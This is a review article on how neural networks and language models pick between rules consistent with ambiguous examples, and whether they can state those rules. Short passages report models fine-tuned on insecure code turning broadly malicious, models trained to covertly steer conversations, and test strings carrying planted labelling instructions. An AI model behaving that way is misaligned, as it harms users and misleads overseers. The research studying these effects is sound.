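Most models fell into two groups, one for each rule. A third, smaller group labelled a probe True if it began with an opening bracket and False otherwise. These models can't have used this first-bracket rule in training, because it mislabels half of the negative training strings and they got at least 99% of such strings right. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. These models could also be described as requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and an opening bracket at the start. That combined rule fits all the training strings and also predicts the answers to the probes, so it is a third candidate, which the experiment was not designed to account for.

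The number of layers and the amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) most strongly affected which rule a model learned. One-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned towards it more than three-layer models did. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that networks learn the simplest rule, unless which rule is simplest depends on the network. In two-layer and three-layer models, the seed also affected which rule they learned.

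*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, which also tested a counting rule against a hierarchical one, found that LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while the rule transformers learned varied with their settings and seeds. For English questions, however, LSTMs almost always learned the linear rule. Calling LSTMs "linear" or "hierarchical" learners therefore makes little sense without naming the task.

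Li and colleagues also tried to predict the applied rule without using probes. They looked for attention heads (parts of a transformer that select which earlier symbols to use) that tracked where a training string broke the nesting condition. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on probes. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with the most common kind of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely, which suggests that the heads predicted the rule even though they made models follow it less closely.

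The choice of rule can be even less predictable in arithmetic. A mathematical group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them, and a multiplication table lists the results. The tables of two different groups can agree on more than half of their entries. In one experiment, small networks trained only on the pairs where two such tables agreed, and the remaining pairs served as probes. Of 10,000 networks trained on two groups with 24 elements each, 6.5% learned the full table of one group, 0.5% learned the other, and 93% learned neither. The networks differed only in their starting weights, because each training step used all the data.

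In the same experiment, some networks first learned one of two larger tables in full, from examples that identified it, and then continued training on only the pairs where the two tables agreed. About 7% of these networks partly lost the table they had learned, while still getting every training pair right. Further training on ambiguous examples can therefore damage a rule that a model already applies correctly, and accuracy on the training set won't reveal the damage.

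In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained models on strings that obeyed two rules, then gave them the beginning of a string that already broke one, to see whether they would still follow the other. In one language, every string started with "b" and contained an even number of "a"s. After a prompt that started with "a", transformers completed the string with an even number of "a"s on 44.5% of attempts on average. The standard deviation across five seeds was 46 percentage points, close to the maximum for that average, so some runs must have nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed. But the transformers also averaged only 39% on ordinary prompts, with a similar spread. Many of them had probably not learned the even-number rule at all, so this is weak evidence about how models choose between rules.

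If a model learns a rule only sometimes, a few training runs can easily fail to show it. If 20% of seeds lead to the hierarchical rule, the chance that none of three runs learns it is $0.8^3$, or 51%. With 50 runs, the chance is about 1 in 70,000.

### Pretrained models

A pretrained language model has a bias before fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues cite work by Mueller and others, who pretrained transformers on text such as Wikipedia, or on speech addressed to children, and then fine-tuned them on ambiguous questions. Pretraining on large amounts of natural language led these models to generalize hierarchically.

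In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an early language model similar to BERT, that had received different amounts of pretraining. In the fine-tuning sets, a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word, and a linguistic feature, such as the form of the main verb, both predicted the label. Models with little pretraining could already represent the linguistic features but tended to classify by the surface ones. Models came to prefer the linguistic features only after much more pretraining.

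A year later, Lovering and colleagues asked whether one could predict, before fine-tuning, which feature a model would use. They measured *extractability*, which is how easily a simple classifier can read a feature from the model's internal representations. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they found that a feature's influence depended on its extractability after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. A fully ambiguous set provides equal evidence for both features, so the model should use the more extractable one. For the lizard strings, one would measure how easily "contains 'lizard'" and "six or more words" can be read from the pretrained model, then predict that the fine-tuned model will apply the one that is easier to read.

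*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts an earlier finding from image recognition. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that networks given two equally predictive image features usually favoured the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. Sometimes a network even relied on a less predictive feature because it was easier to read. The 2023 study that summarised Lovering's work extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and reported a similar bias. Si and colleagues note that extractability is harder to apply to examples in a prompt.

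RoBERTa and the methods of those years are now old, and newer models may rely on different features. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with a fully ambiguous fine-tuning set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, all either positive reviews that mention ambiance or negative reviews that don't. The 4,279 probes are positive reviews that don't mention ambiance and negative reviews that do. The model learned the shortcut of predicting positive sentiment when "ambiance" appeared, rather than the intended task. The experiment wasn't designed to compare many pairs of features, so it can't show how often current models rely on a keyword rather than the meaning of a text.

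Other recent work studies training sets that are ambiguous in a looser sense. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a collection of insecure code that Betley and colleagues used in 2025. A language model wrote the examples after being instructed to act as someone who hides security flaws on purpose. Every example therefore fits both "write insecure code" and "behave like a malicious person". Questions unrelated to code serve as probes, because only the second description predicts harmful answers to them. Models fine-tuned on this code gave such answers, but not when Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code and presented it as teaching material.

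Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then changed what a model learned without changing the training examples. They fine-tuned it once and found the dominant direction of change at each place where fine-tuning altered the weights. They then started again from the original model and blocked changes in those directions during fine-tuning. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed all the harmful answers to general questions and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. The method depends on the unwanted trait having a larger and more uniform effect on the weights than the task does. Where it works, it shows directly that the model could learn the task from those examples without learning the broader behaviour.

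If a few examples separate two features, a model may learn a tendency instead of a strict rule. Murray and colleagues studied the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appeared in answers to two-part mathematics questions in the training data for the model Tülu 3. They trained models on varying numbers of answers with and without the phrase. A model trained on no answers with the phrase never used it, and how often the other models used it depended on the mixture. In contrast, the stable runs of Qin and colleagues applied one rule to every probe.

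The random seed also affects how pretrained models behave after fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned each language model three times on the same instructions, with a different seed each time, and measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those people make. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, although averages across seeds were more stable. The fine-tuning data were not designed to be ambiguous, so it is still an open question how much seeds change a current model's choice between two candidate rules.

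### Controlled causes and chosen rules

These experiments can identify causes. Qin and colleagues changed only the copied statements and reused the same 50 seeds, so the difference in results had to come from the statements. McCoy and colleagues likewise changed only the limit on an LSTM's internal values, so the limit must have caused the LSTM's shift towards the hierarchical rule. Nobody can run such a comparison on a finished commercial model, because its training data and design are fixed and mostly secret.

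Qin and colleagues used a very simple setting, with a vocabulary of 72 words, and warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks. Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less as models grow, though not to disappear. Even if they are right, a large model could still learn an unintended rule, possibly the same one with every random seed.

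The experimenter also chooses which rules to compare. Most of the networks trained on multiplication tables learned neither group, and some of the bracket classifiers followed a pattern that matched neither planned rule. Natural text is consistent with many more rules, so a model trained on it may follow neither rule in a pair such as "surface or linguistic" or "keyword or length".

A network that can only label brackets or rearrange a sentence has no stated rule to compare with the one it applies. That comparison requires a model that can describe its own classifications in words.

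## Models given ambiguous examples in the prompt

Putting the examples in a prompt requires no training, so an experimenter can easily test one model on many pairs of rules. In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran their experiments on two versions of GPT-3: the base model, which was trained only to continue text, and text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions.

They compared 23 rival features with the standard labels of four kinds of dataset: whether a review is positive, whether an online comment is toxic, whether one sentence implies another (*entailment*), and whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes. The labels in the prompt were 1 and 0, which gave no hint about the task. The table shows how often each model followed the standard label on the 1,200 probes, averaged over three sets of 16 examples. The rival feature's score is the remainder, and some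 rows average over similar features.

| Standard label | Rival feature | Base GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment | Contains a word in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Sentiment | Topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
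| Entailment | Genre | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Second sentence is shorter | 47.7% | 72.7% |
| Entailment | Negation | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer to question | Question word | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Answer to question | Word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Answer to question | Contains "same as" | 34.0% | 68.0% |
| Answer to question | Passage length | 37.8% | 74.6% |
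| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Race | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Toxicity | Religion | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Contains a word in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |

With reviews, both models followed sentiment and almost ignored form. When every positive review in the prompt was short and every negative one long, for example, text-davinci-002 classified 98.6% of the probes by sentiment. The exception was that base GPT-3 split almost evenly between sentiment and topic, but topic is also content, so this result doesn't count against a preference for meaning over form.

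In most comparisons on the entailment and question-answering tasks, base GPT-3 leaned towards the rival feature. It did so most strongly with genre (for example, whether the sentences came from government documents or fiction), which it followed on 88.5% of probes. Text-davinci-002 leaned towards the standard label in all these comparisons, though less strongly than with reviews.

Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, its scores can't distinguish a preference for meaning from a preference for familiar tasks, because the standard label in all four tasks depends on meaning and is also the one researchers have used for years. Separating the two would require a rule about meaning that nobody has turned into a benchmark, such as "mentions something breakable".

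Base GPT-3's low entailment scores may reflect a lack of ability more than a preference. In one condition, Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones on which the rules disagree, and labelled these by entailment. The base model's average entailment score rose from 32% to 53%, about what guessing would give, so it had stopped following the rival features without starting to follow entailment.

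The same doubt applies to toxicity, where Si and colleagues saw no clear preference. Even when half of the examples favoured toxicity over the rival feature, text-davinci-002 followed it on only 57.5% of probes, so it may have had trouble recognising what the annotators counted as toxic. Base GPT-3 showed some preference here, following capitals on 67.6% of probes and length on 63.4%.

### What moves the applied rule

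Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering a model towards one of the two rules:

- *Label words* replaced 1 and 0 with words related to the feature, such as "short" and "long", often after a brief question like "Length?".
- An *instruction* at the start of the prompt described the rule.
- An *explanation* after each example gave the feature as the reason for the label, as in "The review ends with a period. Therefore, the answer is 0."
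- *Tie-breaking examples*, on which the rules disagree, replaced half of the ambiguous ones.

The table gives the average percentage-point change in the score of the intended rule. The columns for the standard label leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.

| | Towards standard label, base GPT-3 | Towards standard label, text-davinci-002 | Towards rival, base GPT-3 | Towards rival, text-davinci-002 |
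| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting score | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Tie-breaking examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model. For text-davinci-002, explanations that named the rival feature had a larger effect than eight examples consistent only with the rival rule.

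These averages combine very different results for different features. In the entailment task, label words raised text-davinci-002's score for one genre rule (government or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5%, but lowered its score for the length rule from 27.3% to 22.8%. Si and colleagues conclude that it is hard to steer models towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap.

But label words did work for length in reviews, where "short" and "long" raised the score from 1.4% to 72.3%. In the entailment task, the length labels were "yes" and "no" after the question "Shorter?", and those words are equally natural answers to the question of whether one sentence implies another. Other results for text-davinci-002 show a similar pattern:

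| Rival feature | Label words | With 1 and 0 | With label words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic of review | movie / other | 7.6% | 99.5% |
| Question word | be / do | 20.3% | 99.9% |
| Passage length | long / short | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| Final punctuation mark | other / period | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Capitals in review | yes / no | 1.6% | 12.8% |
| Word overlap, entailment | yes / no | 39.2% | 36.1% |
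| Word overlap, question answering | yes / no | 28.7% | 21.5% |

Labels that name the feature's values had a large effect, except when the feature was punctuation, while "yes" and "no" had little effect. The features with yes-or-no labels may also be harder to detect, which could explain the difference. Repeating the entailment test with "shorter" and "longer" as labels would help show whether the labels are responsible.

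With eight tie-breaking examples in favour of the punctuation rule, text-davinci-002 followed it on only 2.0% of probes, up from 0.9% before. At the 5% error rate used earlier to illustrate Bayes' theorem, each such example multiplies the odds of the punctuation rule by 19, and eight multiply them by about 17 billion. Any learner that gave the rule a reasonable chance at the start would have switched to it. Text-davinci-002 either never treated punctuation as a possible rule or couldn't pick it out from the examples. By contrast, eight tie-breaking examples in favour of the topic rule raised the score for that rule from 7.6% to 99.3%. Si and colleagues relate such results to the idea that a model uses examples partly to recognise a task it has already learned, rather than only to learn the link between inputs and labels.

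Some of the apparent successes are doubtful. Explanations meant to steer base GPT-3 toward word overlap, the rival rule to entailment, brought it to exactly 50.0% for each rule. A model that gives every probe the same label would get the same score, so the explanations may only have broken GPT-3's ability to classify.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examines how Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, internally uses unambiguous examples when a prompt also contains ambiguous ones. The prompts mixed verb pairs that clearly show the past tense with pairs that also fit plain copying, such as "cut" and "cut". The researchers replaced the information that flowed from the examples to the model's answer. Replacing it for the ambiguous pairs did not significantly reduce accuracy, but replacing it for the unambiguous pairs with values from a fully ambiguous prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero.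 Accuracy also fell drastically when those values came from a prompt with no ambiguous pairs. This suggests that the model encodes an unambiguous example differently when ambiguous ones accompany it.

### People and models on the same prompts

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared language models with human participants. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, uses simple sentences with two features each. The six features form three pairs:

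- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the location is indoors or outdoors
- whether a leader is religious or secular, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she"
- whether the sentence has a proper noun, and whether it has a negation

In the first experiment, a prompt contained two labelled sentences and a third to label. For example, "The hawk is in the canyon" is X and "The director is in the museum" is Y. The probe "The hiker is in the meadow" is Y if the label depends on the subject and X if it depends on the location. Half of the conditions included an informative instruction, such as "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". The other half replaced the feature with the words "category withheld".

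With the informative instruction, people scored 100% on every feature but one. Text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did much worse, including base GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model of similar size from AI21. This agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that instructions barely helped the base model.

Without it, the average accuracy doesn't measure preferences. The experimenters picked the correct feature at random, so a participant who always went by location would be right half the time, the same as one who guessed. On most individual features, people scored around 50%, but they scored 100% when the correct feature was negation, although they had not been told to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people have an inductive bias towards negation that the models lack. Only 51 people took part in this condition, or about eight per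 feature. The chance that eight people all guess correctly is 1 in 256, and the chance of that happening for at least one of six features is about 2%. So the preference is probably real, but the sample is too small to show how strong it is.

In the second experiment, models and people labelled 20 sentences in a row and received the correct answer after each. The two features now varied independently, so each new sentence had an even chance of breaking the tie. The probability that both rules still fit after $n$ examples is

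$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

which is about 6% after five examples and 1 in 500,000 after 20. Tamkin and colleagues compared everyone with a *Bayesian oracle*, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the rule and makes no mistakes afterwards. All the models fell well short of it. Text-davinci-002 did best and clearly beat the 96 human participants, who did about as well as Curie, a much smaller version of GPT-3. Since the ambiguity usually disappears within a few sentences, this experiment mostly measures how well a learner uses tie-breaking evidence, and says little about which rule it would choose without any.

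Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts improved this skill. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned base GPT-3 on 272 such prompts, which involved two of the three pairs of features, then tested it on the third pair. It matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied produced no improvement, so training on the format alone was not enough.

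In a more practical test, they asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named people. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and used a data centre in Japan, so they fit both "always use this data centre" and "choose a data centre to match the name". When the next name was White American, the model chose a different region far more often than when it was Indian or Greek. The rule it applied depended on the probe, which an average over all the names would have hidden. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the probe's, which showed that the name should not matter, almost eliminated the errors for that group.

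Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the models could name the feature. After the 20 labelled sentences, they asked text-davinci-002 what the withheld category was and asked text-davinci-003 for its best guess. The models sometimes answered correctly, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other four features. When the labels depended on outdoor locations, one type of wrong answer was "animals", the rival rule that the examples had already ruled out. The test was small, with 10 or 20 answers per feature, and the researchers counted the reply "The category is withheld" as a failure even though it is literally true. Because they asked only after the examples had ruled out the rival rule, the test can't show which rule a model would state while both still fit.

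### Measurements on newer models

The models in both studies are long out of date. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of Si and colleagues' experiment on a current model or on a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on work from 2023 for the claim that GPT models prefer sentiment to features such as particular words. It is therefore unknown whether current models still prefer meaning to form, although several experiments from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the question.

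The evidence against a general preference for meaning comes from small models. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, built prompts from the eight shortest examples of one class and the eight longest of the other, so the labels fit both the standard task and a rule based on length. They report results for five open models with up to 8 billion parameters on two difficult tests, HANS (whether one sentence implies another) and PAWS (whether two sentences are paraphrases). Accuracy fell on inputs whose length didn't match the examples of their class, so the models had picked up the length rule. On HANS, the effect appeared when the average lengths of the two classes differed by only about three words. Within one family of models, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently more or less prone to it.

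These results resemble those of base GPT-3, which also tended to follow surface features on sentence pairs. An easy cue helps a model more when the task is hard for it, so the results don't show that the same models would follow length rather than sentiment in film reviews.

The effect of length appeared at around eight examples and usually grew as Schoch and Ji added more, up to 32. This conflicts with the Bayesian argument that further ambiguous examples don't change the odds between two rules. One possible reason is that small models need several examples to detect the pattern in length. Another is that the choice of examples was informative, since a random draw would almost never produce only the longest texts of one class and the shortest of the other.

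Larger models have shown a preference for simple rules. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of bits whose labels fit two rules, copying the first bit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. Small transformers that they trained behaved similarly. These learned from two kinds of random sequence, one in which each symbol depended only on the previous symbol and one in which it depended on the previous three. Any sequence of the first kind could also be explained as one of the second, but the models predicted its next symbol from the last symbol alone.

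Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a learner considers a family of 4 simple rules and a family of 256 complex rules equally likely, and the rules within each family equally likely too. Each simple rule then starts with a probability of 1/8 and each complex rule with 1/512. If one rule from each family fits the examples, the simple rule is still 64 times as likely as the complex one.

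This explanation is hard to apply to GPT-3's choices. "Ends with an exclamation mark" is far simpler to program than "expresses a positive opinion", yet GPT-3 chose sentiment almost every time. Simplicity can account for both results only if it means simplicity for the model. A model that has read millions of reviews may already have a representation of sentiment and nothing comparable for final punctuation. Simplicity in this sense is close to extractability in fine-tuning research, and it likewise needs to be measured before looking at the probe results.

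Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5, all since superseded. In one experiment, the model was told that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and had to choose one of these names for a yellow cube or a green sphere. The researchers presented the objects as photographs or descriptions. On average the models moderately preferred shape to colour, and in this experiment the preference was stronger with photographs.

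With descriptions, word order mattered. Models relied more on shape after "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after "an object that has color red and shape cube", although the two contain the same information and fit the same candidate rules. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the feature mentioned first as the important one, since people tend to mention what is relevant. An experimenter who always puts colour first, as in "green cube", may therefore mistake an effect of phrasing for a stable preference between colour and shape.

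In another experiment, Allen and colleagues gave models only three examples of one category, all with the same shape and colour. When the examples were descriptions, GPT-4o and Claude rejected every new object that matched in only one respect. The bias score was the share of shape matches a model accepted minus the share of colour matches, which is zero here. Like the pooled probe score, it can't distinguish a model that requires both properties from one that has no preference.

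Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's choice between rules can be a matter of degree. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* used examples such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where the second item could be the missile's producer or its country. Compared with clear examples such as "Gmail: Google", these prompts weakened the internal activity associated with the producer task and triggered activity associated with the country task. A label or a one-word answer shows only which task the model performed. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* found lower accuracy with ambiguous examples in Qwen models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, so ambiguity remains a problem in much larger models than those Schoch and Ji tested.

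The most recent model in this group is GPT-5.4-mini, which *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested on text games with hidden rules. One version gave characters and objects ordinary names, and the other used nonsense names such as "vrel" so that the model couldn't use what it knew about the world to guess the rule. The change made practically no difference to how well the model completed the games or identified their rules. This result is compatible with a strong pull towards familiar meanings, because the games tested whether a model could find the one correct rule. A model can do that equally well with either kind of name and still favour the more meaningful rule when two rules fit.

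## Can a model state a rule when only one fits?

A model that sorts the lizard strings by length but claims to look for "lizard" may be wrong about itself, or it may just be bad at describing rules. In the test by Tamkin and colleagues, GPT-3 models often couldn't name the feature behind the labels, even after 20 examples had ruled out the rival feature. A simple check is to give a model examples that fit only one simple rule, make sure it labels new strings by that rule, and then ask it to state the rule. If it can't, a wrong answer on an ambiguous set is weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

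### How ArticulateRules works

Sherburn and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, called ArticulateRules. It has 29 rule templates, such as "contains the word W", "does not start with the word W", "contains a French word" and "words are in alphabetical order". A program picks the word W, generates strings of five lower-case words or digits, and labels each string True or False. The prompt tells the model that the pattern is very simple and can be explained in plain English, then lists the labelled strings. The model has to do one of three things:

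- label a new string
- choose between two descriptions of the rule, only one of which fits the examples
- describe the rule in its own words

When the researchers tried the task themselves, they needed at least 16 examples to work out every rule. The prompts contained 32 or 64.

A prompt made only of ordinary strings would be an ambiguous training set, because it wouldn't show whether "DOG" or a synonym counts as "dog". Nobody could grade the model's answer without further probes.

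For this reason, half of the examples in the prompt experiment were altered strings. The 15 kinds of alteration included replacing "cat" with "gato", misspelling "receive", splitting "frog" into "fro g", and inserting instructions such as "This is a True input. Please label it as such." The labels on these strings show which variants count under the rule. To test classification on one kind of alteration, the researchers left that kind out of the examples, so the model had to extend the rule to a kind it had not been shown.

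The labels sometimes depend on details that the plain-English rule omits. One prompt for "contains the word 'card'" includes the string *The input contains the word "card".* with the label False. The program probably treats the quotation marks and full stop as part of the word. A careful reader could take this example as evidence against the correct answer.

In a free-form answer, a model might state a rule that differs from the intended one but accurately describes its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues decided to count such an answer as correct because they wanted to know whether the model could describe its behaviour. They reviewed by hand 200 of the 480 free-form answers from the prompt experiment and hundreds more from a later fine-tuning experiment. Every answer they reviewed either gave the intended rule or contradicted the examples, so they never had to do this.

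### What GPT-3 and GPT-4 could state

Asking a model to explain a rule it doesn't follow makes little sense, so for each model Sherburn and colleagues kept only the three rules on which it classified ordinary strings most accurately. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right description of two | States the rule in its own words |
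| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

Each model gave 96 free-form answers, 32 per rule. GPT-4 got 69 right and GPT-3 got 7. GPT-3 labelled altered strings almost as well as GPT-4, so a difference in applying the rules can't explain the large difference in stating them.

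GPT-4 was tested on the three rules that were easiest for it, which may not be the three GPT-3 was tested on. Sherburn and colleagues write that GPT-4 fails on around 30% of rules, but that figure is the share of its answers that were wrong. GPT-4 stated one rule correctly every time and the other two about 58% of the time on average.

GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, while the other four models had only learned to continue text. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it had to choose between two descriptions, so it may not have been able to use the question. Sherburn and colleagues accept that instruction training could explain part of the gap, but they argue that it can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-3 still did badly after being fine-tuned.

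### Training GPT-3 to follow rules and explain them

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 classified ordinary strings with over 90% accuracy for only five of the 29 rules. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and including solved tasks made no significant difference. Asking for reasoning first didn't help either. In one case, where the rule was that the words were in reverse alphabetical order, text-davinci-003 collected dozens of words from the strings labeled True, proposed a rule that required a long list of them, and gave the wrong label.

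Fine-tuning on 300 ordinary examples raised the number of rules the model applied with over 90% accuracy to 20. Sherburn and colleagues kept ten that the model now applied perfectly to ordinary strings, and trained it on another 500 examples with altered strings. The model then classified both ordinary and altered strings with over 90% accuracy on all ten rules.

The model then failed to state any of the rules in 200 free-form answers. The researchers next trained it on correct explanations of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. For the multiple-choice task, they held out two rules at a time so that the model couldn't find the answer by elimination.

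| Rule | Multiple choice, before training on explanations | Multiple choice, after | Free-form, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains W at least k times | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Contains W | 59.7% | 95.2% | 5% |
| Contains both W and W′ | 83.7% | 94.6% | 0% |
| Does not contain W | 16.5% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 64.5% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Contains W and a digit | 68.2% | 76.0% | 15% |
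| Starts with W | 32.4% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Does not start with W | 8.3% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Ends with W | 44.2% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81.1% | 49.6% | 40% |

The average multiple-choice score rose from 54% to 79%, but seven rules stayed at 0% in the free-form task. The two tasks don't seem to measure the same ability, since the model had both its best free-form score and its worst multiple-choice score on the sorted-order rule.

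The model scored low on the two negative rules. Before training on explanations, it chose the wrong description of "does not start with W" 92% of the time. A model that lacked the information would have been wrong only about half the time, so something in the wording must have led this one to the wrong option.

Many wrong free-form answers were partly right. When the rule was "ends with 'sharp'", the model answered that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. When the rule was "contains 'bat' at least 3 times", it answered that the input repeats "bat" and contains "bat". The model had often found the right word but not the condition on it. Marking such answers as completely wrong hides this partial success, although a user who relied on them would still mispredict some labels.

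Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple classifier at the end of the network, which turns the final internal state into True or False. The model might have no way to describe such a classifier in words. They didn't test this idea. GPT-3 may also have been too weak at describing rules for any of this training to help, since it managed only 7% with its best rules in the prompt experiment.

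### Newer tests with examples in the prompt

Most of this work was finished by June 2023, and there seems to be no published rerun of ArticulateRules on a model from 2025 or 2026. The performance of current models is therefore unknown, but since GPT-4 scored 72%, they would likely score much higher on the easiest rules.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, also tested GPT-4, on a harder set of rules. They adapted an experiment in which people learned the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from coloured shapes of various sizes. They gave GPT-4 a growing list of labelled objects. At each step it stated the rule and then labelled the next group.

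For the 34 rules that needed only "and", "or", "not" and "either but not both", the rule GPT-4 stated agreed with 96.3% of its labels. But at the end, the stated rule was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1% of cases. For example, when the true rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 stated "large and blue". The other 78 rules involved comparisons between objects, such as "the only blue object". GPT-4 didn't state any of these correctly at the end, but in a sample of them its stated rules agreed with 95.5% of its labels.

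So a model can state a wrong rule that describes its own labels well. The order of the task probably helped, because GPT-4 wrote down the rule before labelling and could then follow what it had written. Asking for the rule first also lowered its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, from 98.7% to 93.4% for the simpler rules. This makes the 96.3% weak evidence that GPT-4 could have described a rule it was already applying. (People may find this hard too. In the original experiment, participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to use.)

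Writing down candidate rules and testing them can help a model find the right one. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) reports that models given labelled examples often fit the labels without recovering the rule. Having a model propose rules as programs and check them worked better, even when the comparison model had the same tools but returned only labels. With an ambiguous set, though, such checks would accept any rule that fits the examples.

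### Rules learned in fine-tuning, with no examples in view

In all these tests, the examples were in the prompt when the model stated its rule. If the examples appear only during fine-tuning, the model can't infer the rule from them later and has to rely on what training stored in its weights.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by three and rounding down. Each function had a random six-letter name. Each ordinary training document gave one input and its output, which many functions would fit, so only the documents together identified the function. The researchers then asked the model what the named function computed, without showing it any examples. GPT-3.5 could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions but had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication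 and addition. It also did well with functions such as "add 883", which it is unlikely to have seen often before.

A model might sometimes answer "add 14" regardless of what it had learned, so Treutlein and colleagues measured how often it gave the same definition when they asked about one of the other names. A model that gave one of the 19 definitions regardless of the name would be right one time in 19. GPT-3.5 did clearly better than this baseline.

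In another task, GPT-3.5 learned the distances between an unnamed city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, then named the city correctly 56% of the time. GPT-3.5 did worse when the training data mixed two unnamed functions. It reproduced the training outputs almost perfectly but often failed to pick the right pair of functions from a list, though it beat the baseline.

For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 training documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on three of the five. The researchers had chosen the tasks to showcase learning from fine-tuning and made no effort to improve the prompts, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning generally makes rules easier to state.

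In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues asked models about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of their set-ups with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). In one, the model learned to prefer risky gambles to safe rewards. In another, it learned to write insecure code. In the third, it learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a target word, such as "ring", without the model saying it. None of the training taught the model to describe these habits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one of Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

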